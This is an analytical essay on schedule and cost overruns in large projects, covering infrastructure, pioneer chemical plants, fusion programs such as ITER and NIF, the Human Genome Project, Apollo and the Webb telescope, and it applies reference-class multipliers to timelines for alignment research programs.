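| Type of project | Number | Average overrun | Median overrun | 80 percent overran by no more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 133 | 28 percent | 20 percent | 61 percent |
| Roads | 340 | 20 percent | 11 percent | 57 percent |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 17 percent | 4 percent | 40 percent |
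| Buildings | 112 | 32 percent | 5 percent | 68 percent |
| IT systems | 1,318 | 28 percent | 0 percent | 58 percent |

The typical building or IT system finished nearly on time, but one in five took more than 50 percent longer than planned. The averages leave out the most extreme 5 percent of projects at each end, so the averages for all projects are probably higher.

Delays are worse for dams, averaging 45 percent according to preliminary figures in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014). A delay of that size turns a ten-year plan into 14.5 years. Cantarelli and colleagues also cite average delays of 74 percent for hydropower and 23 percent for transport. Since many dams generate hydropower, the gap between 45 and 74 percent is probably due as much to the choice of projects as to the engineering.

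In 2025 Benjamin Sovacool's group at Boston University published a study of 662 energy projects in 83 countries. Hurley, writing for the university, reports that the average project finished almost two years late and cost 40 percent more than expected. Nuclear plants had the longest delays and an average cost overrun of 102.5 percent. Solar farms and transmission lines often finished early or under budget.

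A project's cost overrun is a poor stand-in for its delay. Flyvbjerg found that each extra year of construction was associated with only 4.64 percentage points of additional cost overrun, so a project can be very late without being enormously over budget. In their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which draws on more than 16,000 projects, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner report that only 8.5 percent met both their budget and their schedule.

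### When the average is useless

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme overruns are common enough to dominate the average. Statisticians often describe such a tail with a Pareto distribution, in which the probability that a multiplier exceeds x is

(m / x)^α, for x at or above m.

Here m is the point where the tail begins and α is the Pareto exponent. A smaller α means a fatter tail. If m is 1 and α is 3, one project in eight has a multiplier above 2, one in 64 has a multiplier above 4, and the average is 1.5.

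If α is 1, half the projects have a multiplier above 2, a quarter have one above 4, and the average multiplier is infinite. Projects with multipliers between 1 and 2 contribute about 0.69 to the average, those between 2 and 4 contribute another 0.69, and every further doubling adds the same amount. The average of past projects therefore never stabilizes, and one new project with an extreme overrun can change it a lot, however large the sample is.

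Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2025), in *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk*, compared 23 types of project and found that only IT had an exponent of 1 or less, which means that the fitted curve has an infinite average. Real IT projects have finite costs because somebody eventually cancels the ones that keep overrunning, but an average taken from past IT projects is still a poor basis for a budget.

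This finding is about cost, and schedules may have thinner tails, partly because sponsors cancel some very late projects, which then drop out of the data. But Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that custom-made work is one source of extreme cost risk, and alignment research is almost entirely custom-made. Forecasters should therefore use medians and other percentiles for alignment research, because one extreme overrun barely changes them.

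### First-of-a-kind chemical plants

Chemical plants that use a process for the first time are closer to research than railways and office buildings, which use familiar technology. The RAND Corporation studied 44 process plants for the US Department of Energy, most of them the first to use their process. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981), in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, analysed 106 cost estimates made at different stages of these projects.

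Companies usually assumed that an estimate made during research and development would be within 40 percent of the final cost. The seven such estimates in the sample averaged 49 percent of the final cost, so a typical plant cost about twice its early estimate. Accuracy improved as the design progressed, and the last estimates averaged 93 percent of the final cost. These comparisons exclude the effects of inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, which together caused only about a quarter of the total underestimate.

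Two factors that planners can know early, new technology and poor project definition, predicted much of the error. Estimates fell further short when more of a plant's cost went on technology that nobody had used commercially; the correlation between that share and the ratio of estimated to actual cost was −0.53. A project was poorly defined if engineers had done little design work or knew little about the site, such as its soil and environmental requirements. Together with the plant's complexity, these two factors explained most of the variation. Merrow, Chapel and Worthing (1979), in *A Review of Cost Estimation in New Technologies*, had already identified both factors as common causes of error across several kinds of technology, which makes it more plausible that they matter in alignment research too.

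Merrow and colleagues recorded how long each stage took but did not compare planned and actual durations, so their results provide no schedule multiplier. Research and development averaged 25 months and construction 24, but the longest research stage lasted 170 months (about 14 years) and the longest construction stage 53. Some of that range reflects the mix of plants, a few of which needed no research. It still suggests that schedules are most likely to go badly wrong in the research stage.

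Work often continued after a plant opened. More than half the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. Hess (1985), in *Review of Cost Improvement Literature with Emphasis on Synthetic Fuel Facilities*, found that fixing basic performance problems in innovative plants typically takes four or five years. A forecast of maturation time that stops at the first working version would leave out the years spent fixing it.

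### Does the correction work?

In the best-known test, *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 large transport projects that the British government approved after adopting reference class forecasting against 50 large public projects from the two decades before. The average cost overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. Of the later projects, 62 percent stayed within budget, and the target was 50 percent. In the United States, where planners did not use the method, 53 percent of 68 comparable projects stayed within budget, and the target was 70 percent.

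A larger budget produces some of this improvement automatically. If a project estimated at £100 million costs £138 million, raising the budget to £131 million in advance cuts the overrun to about 5 percent, but the project costs just as much. The more accurate budget still helps whoever has to fund the project. Forecasts for individual projects remained poor, with final costs ranging from 58 percent under budget to 176 percent over.

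The comparison also has weaknesses. The earlier group included many kinds of public project, the later group only transport. Park left out cancelled projects and measured cost increases only after full design. The Department for Transport applies the method to costs alone, so the British results do not show whether the method corrects schedules. The department's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* does support the result on cost. It reports that rail estimates rose by only 7 percent on average between project stages once they included the standard allowances.

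Cantarelli and colleagues reviewed 61 articles and found generally positive but mixed results for reference class forecasting. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method gave the best cost forecasts before design, but other statistical methods did better afterwards. Iceland's road agency had little to gain from it because its estimates were already fairly accurate. A researcher who followed a Danish project costing billions of kroner found no improvement, and blamed the many interested parties who shaped the estimates.

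Several studies in the review combined the outside view with details of the project. In one simulation, the combination produced smaller errors than either approach alone. This is encouraging for forecasting moonshots, where the details matter and the reference class is weak, but nearly all the evidence comes from construction and engineering.

An allowance can also stop worthwhile projects. A study of 57 World Bank-financed hydropower projects found that the method would have prevented some bad dams but also rejected some good ones, with no overall economic gain. Also, if a funder announces that it will double every schedule, some researchers will halve theirs before submitting them, and the data behind the multiplier will no longer apply.

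### Starting the clock

Any allowance taken from these data depends on the baseline from which overruns are measured, which Flyvbjerg and his critics dispute. The critics would measure from the contract, which comes later than Flyvbjerg's baseline. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that even the formal decision to build often comes well after the real decision, and that overruns are usually much larger when measured from the real one.

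For the chemical plants, the cost multiplier was about 2 when measured from estimates made during research and development, but only about 1.08 when measured from the last estimates. A planner who applied the 1.08 to an early research proposal would greatly underestimate its cost.

Oxford Global Projects found that risk falls between the early business case and final approval mainly because extreme overruns become rarer, and that the typical overrun changes less. The railway figures start from the decision to build, when planners know the route and have costed the work. Alignment roadmaps come much earlier in a project, so extreme delays are likely to be more common for alignment projects than in the table.

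### Projects that are missing or don't match

Most of these databases include only completed projects, so they can't be used to estimate the probability that a project is never finished. Fox remembered that 40 percent of textbook teams gave up. If the same share of projects is abandoned here, a schedule long enough for 80 percent of the projects that finish gives a new project only a 48 percent chance of finishing on time (80 percent of 60 percent).

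Even data on completed projects may leave out the worst ones. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that managers with embarrassing results have a reason to withhold their data, and that organisations that keep good records probably also manage their projects better. They conclude that their own samples understate overruns.

Choosing comparable projects is also difficult. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 52 projects in which forecasts became more accurate as the reference class matched more features of the new project, but each extra feature left fewer projects to compare and made the results less reliable. One solution is to keep a broad class and give more weight to the most similar projects. Another is to group projects by novelty and complexity instead of industry. Researchers have proposed this for fusion power plants because nobody has built one, and it makes sense for alignment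 moonshots for the same reason.

### "Our project is unique"

Planners often object that no earlier project resembles theirs. Flyvbjerg calls the tendency to see one's own project as singular "uniqueness bias" and argues that it stops people learning from others. In a 2024 study of 219 projects, he and three co-authors found that projects that people considered more unique performed worse.

That correlation may instead arise because unusual projects really are harder, in which case the managers were right about them. Graham Winch, who studies project management, argues that very large projects are relatively unique, although their promoters sometimes make them more so than necessary.

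Whether a project is really unique may not matter much for a forecast. If it only seems unique, its planners should use the ordinary reference class. If it really is unique, the data on chemical plants suggest that it will overrun by more than familiar projects do. Neither case justifies keeping the original date. A planner who wants a shorter allowance needs evidence of a specific advantage, such as a finished design or a record of accurate estimates.

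### Research with no known design

Some parts of alignment moonshots are close enough to engineering for these figures to be useful. Schons's five-year estimate for mapping a mouse brain is as long as the railway plan, so the railway data would suggest allowing six years for an even chance of finishing and about eight for an 80 percent chance. If the early estimates for chemical plants are a fair comparison, the map would cost about $200 million instead of $100 million. These corrections are rough, but researchers already know most of the steps in making the map.

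The same arithmetic is much less convincing for agent theory. The railway multipliers turn Wentworth's three years for the core theory, counted from December 2021, into 3.6 years for an even chance and 4.8 years for an 80 percent chance, or mid-2025 and the autumn of 2026. If the next major piece is still missing in December 2026, the theory has already taken longer than the 80 percent estimate. One late program could be bad luck, but a delay would also be expected if construction multipliers were too small for theory.

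There is good reason to think this correction works less well for research than for railways. A railway's planned duration comes from adding up known tasks, and past overruns show how far off such sums usually are. Even the early estimates for chemical plants were for a particular process and product. When nobody knows which theorems a theory needs, the planned duration is closer to a guess, and multiplying a guess by 1.6 does not make it much better. Love and other critics of reference class forecasting similarly argue that past data can account for familiar risks but not for new problems.

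Forecasters can use construction data for the parts of a moonshot that people already know how to build, such as scanning a brain or installing computers. For the parts that still depend on a discovery, construction figures are best treated as a lower limit. A realistic estimate for those parts needs a reference class of research programs that includes failed ones.

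## What the record of fusion research shows

Fusion research is a closer comparison for an alignment moonshot than a railway is, because it has decades of dated forecasts behind it and still has not reached its goal. Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The nuclei repel each other, so researchers have to heat the fuel to more than 100 million degrees and hold it together long enough to react. At that temperature the fuel is a plasma, a gas of charged particles. Most power plant designs hold the plasma with magnets, often in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. Others crush a pellet of fuel with lasers. As of November 2026, nobody had built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes, according to nuclear-news' *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme* (2026).

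### The early dates

In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that researchers would learn to control fusion within two decades. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* (2021) cites a 1960 report that expected about 250 fusion plants in Europe within 20 years. That forecast's overrun multiplier is now at least 3.3 (66 years divided by 20). Science News' *50 years on, nuclear fusion still hasn’t delivered clean energy* reports that in 1968 David Rose thought full-scale development could begin within five years and that fusion might reach the grid 20 to 30 years later. The late end of that range was 2003.

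The US Energy Research and Development Administration was more careful in its *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), which made the date of a demonstration reactor depend on how much the government spent.

| Plan | Pace of work | Demonstration reactor |
|---|---|---|
| I | Basic research on an arbitrary budget | Possibly never |
| II | New projects wait until money is available | Early 21st century |
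| III | Projects start when the science justifies them | Late 1990s (1998 in the reference case) |
| IV | Money is a secondary concern | Early to mid-1990s |
| V | The government meets every reasonable request at once | About 1990 |

The government did not fund the faster plans. By 1990 it had spent less than a third of the estimated total, and American planners were hoping for a demonstration in about 2020. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Strategic Plan for the Restructured U.S. Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (1996) stopped presenting the program as energy development and made it a science program because of the funding it actually received.

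### Is fusion always 30 years away?

In *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?*, Takeda, Keeley and Managi (2023) tested the joke that fusion is always 30 years away. They collected 45 publications from 1985 to 2022 that mentioned a waiting time and fitted curves to the figures. The table shows the wait for a first plant that supplies electricity and the date each wait implies.

| Year | Average wait in years | Implied date |
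|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is technically wrong and that progress is accelerating. But in the 30 years between the first and last rows, the predicted wait shrank by only a year and a half. If the forecasts had been right, it would have shrunk by a year every year. The implied date held steady after 2012, which is a better sign, though optimism from new private companies may be part of the reason.

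The data are also weak. The search for publications was not systematic, and about a dozen of the publications only repeat the joke that fusion is always decades away. For example, "Fusion has been 50 years away since I was a boy" counts as a forecast of 50 years.

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot forecasts made from 1986 to 2025 and conclude that a conventional magnetic reactor will not arrive in the foreseeable future. They favour rival approaches and, despite documenting decades of missed dates, would be surprised if no reactor of some other kind were running before 2039.

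A physicist with 60 years in the field remembers a different pattern in Physics Today's *Fusion power’s future*. In this account the predicted wait always matched the age of the research: a decade when the work was a decade old, two decades when it was twice that age, and so on. This would be a reasonable forecast if the durations of such programs followed a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1. In that case, for a program that has already run for t years,

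P(T > 2t, given that T > t) = 1/2,

so it has an even chance of needing at least another t years. The physicist's recollection is probably too neat, but the rule is a useful check on a program that has no other measure of progress. The physicist also points out that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

### ITER

ITER is a large tokamak that the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States are building in southern France. Its main goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of 10. The record gain for a magnetic machine is about 0.63, which the JET tokamak in Britain reached in 1997.

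ITER's partners agreed in 2006 on a ten-year plan costing €5 billion, according to Scientific American's *World's Largest Fusion Project Is in Big Trouble, New Documents Reveal*. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* gives the later dates in its timeline.

| Date of plan | First operation | Deuterium–tritium experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 2016 | About 2021 |
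| 2011 | 2019 | |
| 2012 | 2020 | |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

If ITER keeps to its latest plan, first operation will have taken 28 years instead of the 10 planned in 2006, a multiplier of 2.8. Measured from the 2016 plan, it will have taken 18 years instead of 9, a multiplier of 2. The multiplier for the deuterium–tritium experiments, the main reason for building ITER, is 2.2 against the 2006 plan and only 1.2 against the 2016 plan.

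The two milestones differ so much partly because "first operation" now means something different. The 2025 date was for a brief, low-energy test with hydrogen. According to ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024), the 2034 start will use a more complete machine and lead into 27 months of research. The headline delay of nine years therefore overstates the delay to the real experiments, which have slipped about four years since 2016.

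It is hard to say how much of the delay each cause produced. ITER's spokesman told Scientific American that late components and supply problems accounted for about three years, and defective parts for about two. Pieces of the vacuum vessel did not fit precisely enough, and cooling pipes had cracked. He expected the project to deal with many of these problems in parallel. If a three-year delay and a two-year delay overlap completely, the total delay is three years, and preventing only the shorter one would have saved no time.

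Regulatory and management problems added to ITER's delays. In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator stopped assembly, partly because it doubted that the planned radiation shielding was adequate, and heavier shielding might have overloaded the foundations. An independent review in 2014 had already found the project in "a malaise" and recommended a management overhaul. According to World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June*, ITER's director general, Pietro Barabaschi, said that the project would have missed the 2025 date even without the pandemic and the defects.

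ITER's managers knew about the delay before its website showed it. Internal documents that a Scientific American reporter obtained through a lawsuit put the delay at 17 months in November 2021 and about 35 months in June 2022. In early July 2022, the website still gave December 2025 as the starting date. ITER maintains that it had made clear publicly since October 2020 that the date was no longer achievable. Either way, an outsider who relied on the website would have been misled.

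Work has gone much better under the 2024 plan. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025) reports that ITER was completing all its scheduled work. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main modules almost six months early (World Nuclear News, 2026, *In pictures*). They installed the seventh in late November and expect to install the last two by the second quarter of 2027 (Luo, 2026, *全球最大“人造太阳”建造又有新进展*). The regulator has also exempted the vacuum vessel from French rules on pressure equipment, which ITER (2026) expects to save time and money. But ITER still has to weld the modules together, finish the machine and test it before 2034.

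### The National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in Livermore, California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal cylinder. The cylinder's walls turn the light into X-rays, which crush a pellet of fuel. The US government paid for it mainly to study nuclear weapons. Construction began in 1997 and was due to end in the early 2000s, but it took until 2009, roughly twice as long as planned.

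Scientists at the National Ignition Facility planned to reach ignition, where fusion releases more energy than the lasers deliver, by the end of September 2012, and their simulations had predicted that they would succeed. But the best shots from 2010 to 2012 released a few thousand joules, while the lasers delivered well over a million.

The simulations had missed or underestimated several effects. The plasma inside the cylinder scattered some of the laser light, so the X-rays pressed on the pellet unevenly. Small flaws grew as the pellet collapsed, and material from its shell mixed into the fuel and cooled it. Even the extremely thin membrane that held the pellet in place disturbed the collapse. The scientists spent years trying different pellets, cylinders and laser pulses. At first they accepted weaker compression to make the collapse more stable.

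In August 2021 one shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) released about 1.3 million joules, but several attempts to repeat it fell well short. NIF achieved ignition on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 million joules of laser light produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy. By April 2025 it had reached 8.6 million joules. These results are still far from what a power plant would need, since the lasers draw around 300 million joules from the grid for each shot, and Rafelski and Steinmetz note that a plant would have to fire more than once a second.

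Counted from the completion of the building, ignition took almost 14 years instead of three and a half, a multiplier of about 4.

### What private companies promised

Private companies have often promised much earlier dates. Manheimer (2024), in *Fusion It is time to color outside the lines*, lists several that passed without result. Helion predicted it would reach scientific breakeven by 2017. Tri Alpha, now TAE, promised a working commercial reactor between 2015 and 2020. In 2014 Lockheed expected a prototype within five years and a commercial application within ten. Manheimer believes all the fusion start-ups will fail and chose examples that support this view, so the list does not show how often such companies miss their dates.

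None of the fusion companies has a power plant running in late 2026. Helion has agreed to supply Microsoft with electricity from 2028. Commonwealth Fusion Systems once planned to switch on its demonstration tokamak, SPARC, in 2025, but at the start of 2026 it was aiming for 2027. Investors can choose among dozens of companies, so the ones that raise the most money may well be those that most underestimated how long the work will take.

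### Was fusion late because it was underfunded?

Supporters of fusion often say that governments never gave it enough money, and the 1976 plan is good evidence for this. *Energy Balance Within Thermonuclear Reactors* (2021) puts the cost of the plan's fastest version at about $9 billion a year for 11 years, a medium one at $4.5 billion a year for 14 years and a slow one at $3 billion a year for 26 years. Actual American spending averaged about $1 billion a year from 1975 to 1982 and $300–400 million a year from 2000 to 2012, according to *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications*. Sometimes funding stopped just before a project could produce results. In 1986 the Livermore laboratory finished a $372 million machine for testing an alternative to the tokamak, and the government shut it down before it had run a single experiment.

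It is therefore unfair to count the 1998 forecast as a failure, but the lack of money does not show that it was right either, because nobody tested it. *History of Prime Movers and Future Implications* argues that fusion would probably have taken off by the turn of the century if it had received at least $30 billion a year since 1980. Over 20 years that comes to $600 billion, about six times the cost of the fastest 1976 plan. If this figure is right, the 1976 planners badly underestimated the work.

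Underfunding cannot explain all of the later delays. ITER's official cost estimate rose from €5 billion to more than €20 billion, and the project still fell many years behind. NIF had the world's most powerful laser and missed its ignition date by ten years.

### Making money a condition of the forecast

A forecaster can handle funding by giving a separate estimate for each budget, as ERDA did, and then judging how likely each budget is. If b stands for a budget, the probability of finishing by time t is

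P(T ≤ t) = Σ P(b) × P(T ≤ t, given b),

where the sum covers all the budgets considered. Suppose a brain-mapping program has a 30 percent chance of finishing by 2040 with full funding, 10 percent with half, and 1 percent if it has to rely on small grants. If the chances of those budgets are 20, 30 and 50 percent, the overall probability is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.005, or 9.5 percent. A proposal that mentions only the fully funded case would give 30 percent.

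This matters for alignment programs because many have small budgets but plans that assume large ones. Schons's dates for mouse and human brains, for example, depend on money that funders have mostly not promised. If the money does not come and the dates pass, critics will say the science was too hard and supporters will blame the lack of funding. Writing the assumed budget beside each date would settle some of that argument in advance.

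More money also brings diminishing returns. In the 1976 figures, raising spending from $3 billion to $4.5 billion a year saves 12 years, but doubling that to $9 billion saves only three more. Some of the remaining time goes to serial steps, which must wait for earlier ones and which extra people or computers cannot speed up. A funder can look for these by asking a team when it would finish with half, twice and ten times its present budget. If the date hardly changes, something other than money is limiting the program. That is probably true of much of agent theory, where a larger budget would not have shown MIRI's leaders which theorem to look for.

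### Building and understanding

ITER's delays came mostly from construction problems. Its engineers knew what they wanted to build but had trouble building it. Progress on a job like that is fairly easy to measure, because a count such as seven modules out of nine gives a useful indication of how much assembly remains. Scanning a mouse brain would be a similar job.

NIF's second delay came from not understanding how the fuel would behave. The building was finished and the lasers worked, but nobody could have predicted in 2012 how many more surprises there would be. Theoretical research has nothing to manufacture, so its delays can only come from this kind of gap in understanding. NIF's years from 2009 to 2022 are therefore a better comparison for agent theory and the unsolved parts of provable safety than ITER's construction is.

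One case cannot supply a reliable multiplier, and NIF's may be too low for theoretical work. NIF's scientists could measure after each shot whether they were getting closer, while agent theory mostly lacks such a measure, and they eventually succeeded. With NIF's multiplier of about 4, Wentworth's three years for the core theory would become 12, ending in late 2033.

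## What the records of genome and space programs show

Unlike fusion, some ambitious programs have finished on time. The Human Genome Project finished more than two years early, and Apollo put people on the Moon five months before its deadline. But the James Webb Space Telescope launched 14 years after its first target date. All three had substantial government funding and capable staff, so something else must explain most of the difference.

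### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project aimed to read the roughly three billion letters of human DNA. When it began in 1990, Congress was told it would cost about $3 billion in 1991 dollars and finish by the end of 2005. Many scientists doubted these estimates. According to the US National Human Genome Research Institute, the project met its goals in April 2003 for $2.7 billion. It took 12.5 years instead of the planned 15, an overrun multiplier of 0.83.

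Biologists already knew how to read DNA, because Frederick Sanger had published a workable method in 1977, but it was too expensive to use on the whole genome. In 1990 each finished letter cost about $10, so the genome would have cost $30 billion, ten times the budget. The first plan therefore aimed for methods that would cut the price to 50 cents a letter, or $1.5 billion for the genome. By late 2002 the sequencing centres were paying less than 9 cents a letter.

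The project could also measure its progress by counting letters of DNA. About 20 centres in six countries worked on different stretches at the same time, and a slow centre did not stop the others. To predict when they would finish, a forecaster needed to know how fast the rate of work was growing as well as how much work remained. By October 1998, eight years in, the centres had finished only about 6 percent of the sequence. At that average pace, the rest would have taken another 125 years. They finished in under five because the cost per letter kept falling and the centres kept adding machines.

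Competition is the other usual explanation. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would sequence the genome in three years. Five months later the public project adopted a new plan that moved its finish from 2005 to 2003, as the timeline entry *1998* describes. It had a rough draft by June 2000, a year ahead of schedule. Celera probably hurried the draft along. But the US Department of Energy, which helped run the project, notes in *Research Goals* that its planners had already revised the first five-year plan in 1993, five years before Celera existed, because work was going faster than expected.

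How early the Human Genome Project finished depends on what counts as the end. NHGRI's *2003* defines a finished sequence as one with at most one error in 10,000 letters and only a few short gaps. The centres had agreed on that error rate years before, so they did not loosen it to meet the date. NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Results* reports that the sequence covers about 99 percent of the regions that contain genes.

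Roughly 8 percent of the whole genome was missing in 2003, much of it long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not piece together. Researchers published the first gapless human sequence in 2022, using newer machines that read far longer pieces of DNA, and added the Y chromosome a year later. If the goal had been to sequence every letter, the multiplier would be about 2.1 (31.5 years divided by 15) instead of 0.83.

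The medical benefits took longer still. In June 2000 President Clinton said the genome would revolutionise the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most diseases. Ten years later Francis Collins, who had led the public project, wrote that it had not yet directly affected most people's health care. One of the clearest successes, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease, won its first approval in late 2023. It switches off a genetic control that researchers had identified by comparing many people's genomes. Alignment researchers could similarly prove their main theorem on time and then wait decades for a method that AI developers can use.

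### Apollo

In May 1961 President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. The first landing came in July 1969, after 98 of the 103 months available, which gives a multiplier of 0.95.

Apollo's cost estimates were much less accurate than its target date. Early estimates inside NASA ran from about $7 billion to $12 billion, and its administrator, James Webb, raised the figure to $20 billion before passing it on. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the total lunar effort at $28 billion in the dollars of the time, which is 1.4 times Webb's figure and between 2.3 and 4 times the earlier ones. The comparison is rough because the total includes robotic probes and the Gemini flights that prepared for Apollo. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* also explains that even the true cost is hard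 to establish. Still, the government clearly let the cost rise to meet the date, and at its peak NASA took more than 4 percent of all federal spending.

Apollo also began with a head start, and it did not require discovering any new physical principles. Work on the F-1 engine dated from the 1950s, and Wernher von Braun's team had been developing the Saturn rockets since 1958.

NASA also removed some serial steps. Engineers had expected to add each stage of the Saturn V only after the previous one had worked in flight. In 1963 George Mueller, who ran human spaceflight, decided to test the whole rocket on its first flight, which succeeded in 1967. Haste also contributed to a fire during a ground test in January 1967, which killed three astronauts and delayed the first crewed Apollo flight until October 1968. The program still met its deadline, so the schedule must have contained a fair amount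 of slack.

Artemis, NASA's current program to return to the Moon, shows how much those conditions mattered. In March 2019 the White House called for a landing by 2024. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, now gives a date of early 2028 in *NASA* (2026). If NASA meets that date, the multiplier will be about 1.5, even though NASA first landed people on the Moon in 1969. This time NASA gets less than half a percent of federal spending, and its plans keep changing. In early 2026 it added a mission before the landing, dropped an upgraded version of its rocket and paused work on a space station in lunar orbit.

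### The James Webb Space Telescope

The Webb telescope, an infrared observatory about 1.5 million kilometres from Earth, launched on 25 December 2021. The table's earlier dates and costs come from GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2012), the 2018 plan from NASA (2018), and the last plan from GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2021).

| Date of plan | Planned launch | Estimated cost | Overrun multiplier |
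|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 2007 | About $1 billion | 2.8 |
| March 2005 | 2013 | $4.5 billion | 2.0 |
| April 2009 | June 2014 | $5.0 billion | 2.5 |
| September 2011 | October 2018 | $8.8 billion | 1.4 |
| June 2018 | March 2021 | $9.7 billion | 1.3 |
| July 2020 | October 2021 | $9.7 billion | 1.1 |

Reviewers found different causes at different times. About half of the cost growth up to 2005 came from delays, including a year spent waiting for a decision to use a European rocket. More than a third came from new requirements and other changes. In 2006 a review team warned that the project's reserve for surprises was too small and that the 2013 date was not viable. In 2010 an independent panel concluded that the engineers were doing well but that the 2009 budget did not reflect the most probable cost.

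NASA then added money and time, but the telescope fell behind again for other reasons. Thomas Young, who chaired the next review, told Congress that the new 29-month delay had five causes: human errors, hidden defects, lack of experience with parts such as the sunshield, excessive optimism and the complexity of the system. He warned against understating the complexity (Young, 2018). Some of the errors were mundane, such as workers cleaning thruster valves with the wrong solvent, or fasteners coming off the sunshield's cover during a test. Mistakes of this kind delayed the telescope by about a year and a half.

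The tennis-court-sized sunshield and the cooler for one of the instruments were both the first of their kind. The assembled telescope was also too big to unfold fully in a chamber that simulates space, so engineers had to test the pieces, join them and test the larger pieces, in five rounds over about ten years. Many problems therefore appeared late, when a repair delayed all the work after it.

The telescope worked properly when it reached space, unlike its predecessor, Hubble. Hubble was due to launch in 1983 but went up in 1990 with a flawed mirror, as Prince and Smart recount in *Being Certain About Uncertainty*. Astronauts corrected for the flaw in December 1993. Counted from 1977, when Congress approved the money, Hubble's multiplier is about 2.2 for launching and 2.7 for working properly.

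### NASA's projects as a group

Webb was an extreme case among NASA projects. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 major projects that had finished development since 2009 or were in the last phase of development. Thirty of them kept their development costs within 15 percent of the baseline, while three Artemis projects accounted for almost half of the total cost overrun.

The 2026 figures leave out delays that earlier reports had already counted. Only two of the 18 projects in development slipped during the year, by one month each. But one of the two, an experimental supersonic aircraft, had first flown more than three and a half years after its original date, and the other, an Earth-observing radar satellite, had launched more than two and a half years late. Five of the six Artemis-related projects were also under review, so GAO could not yet say how late they would be.

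Across all 18 projects, the delays since their baselines add up to 14 years, an average of about nine months each. The aircraft, the satellite and the Orion crew capsule account for 9.5 of those years. The other 15 projects average less than four months, although many could still slip. The three most delayed projects are now leaving the portfolio, so the total will fall sharply next year even if NASA gets no better at keeping to its schedules.

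Prince and Smart found a similar tail in NASA's costs. Costs grew by a median of 35 percent and a mean of 56 percent after an early review of each project's requirements, and the worst project cost about six times its estimate. They also collected explanations for the growth from NASA's own studies since the 1970s. Poorly defined projects, optimistic estimates, unworkable schedules and weak risk assessments appeared in every decade, so identifying these causes was evidently not enough to remove them.

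### Starting with technology that works

GAO has long advised NASA to wait until a project's technology is mature before committing to a design. By the preliminary design review, GAO expects a prototype to have worked in a relevant environment, which is level 6 on NASA's readiness scale. GAO's *NASA* (2012) reported that 10 of 16 projects had gone ahead with immature technology, while its *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) reported that 9 of 11 had met the standard.

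In one GAO assessment reported by SpaceNews, average delays and cost growth for NASA projects, excluding Webb, had fallen by two-thirds since 2009. GAO attributed part of the drop to more mature technology, but also noted that some of the worst projects had left the sample. The trend alone is therefore weak evidence that mature technology reduces overruns. It is more convincing alongside the record of first-of-a-kind chemical plants, where costs also grew most when much of the technology was new.

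No alignment moonshot's full goal comes close to passing GAO's test, so by that standard any completion date set now is a rough guess.

### Budgeting for a 70 percent chance

Since 2009 NASA has required its large projects to estimate their chance of meeting cost and schedule together. The project team lists all the remaining tasks and gives each a range of durations and costs. It adds specific risks, such as a failed test, with a probability and a consequence for each. A computer then runs the project thousands of times with random values from those ranges. NASA normally commits to a cost c and a date t for which

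P(cost ≤ c and finish ≤ t) = 0.7.

For a 70 percent chance of meeting both its cost and schedule limits, a project would need about an 84 percent chance of meeting each if the two were independent, because 0.84 × 0.84 is about 0.7. Late projects usually cost more too, so the chance needed for each is between 70 and 84 percent. The project manager gets only enough money for a 50 percent chance, and headquarters holds the rest in reserve, partly because managers tend to spend whatever they have.

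Early cost results under NASA's confidence level rule looked good. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NASA’s Joint Cost and Schedule Confidence Level Process* (2015) reports that five of the first ten projects to launch under the rule stayed within budget, and only two overran by more than 10 percent. In the decade before the rule, 85 percent of large projects went over budget, with average cost growth of 53 percent.

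Some of that improvement came from the choice of baseline. The audit lists the Curiosity Mars rover as only 3 percent over budget because NASA had reset the budget after the rover missed its 2009 launch. The rover cost 83 percent more than its original 2006 baseline. The auditors cautioned that the ten projects were mostly small and that good management might explain some of the successes.

Later studies seem to disagree. Lang, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of policy changes on NASA science mission cost & schedule growth*, concluded that the policy had reduced both cost growth and delay. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA’s JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions under the policy with 25 others and found no benefit. Schedules grew by an average of 29.1 percent with the policy and 27.7 percent without it.

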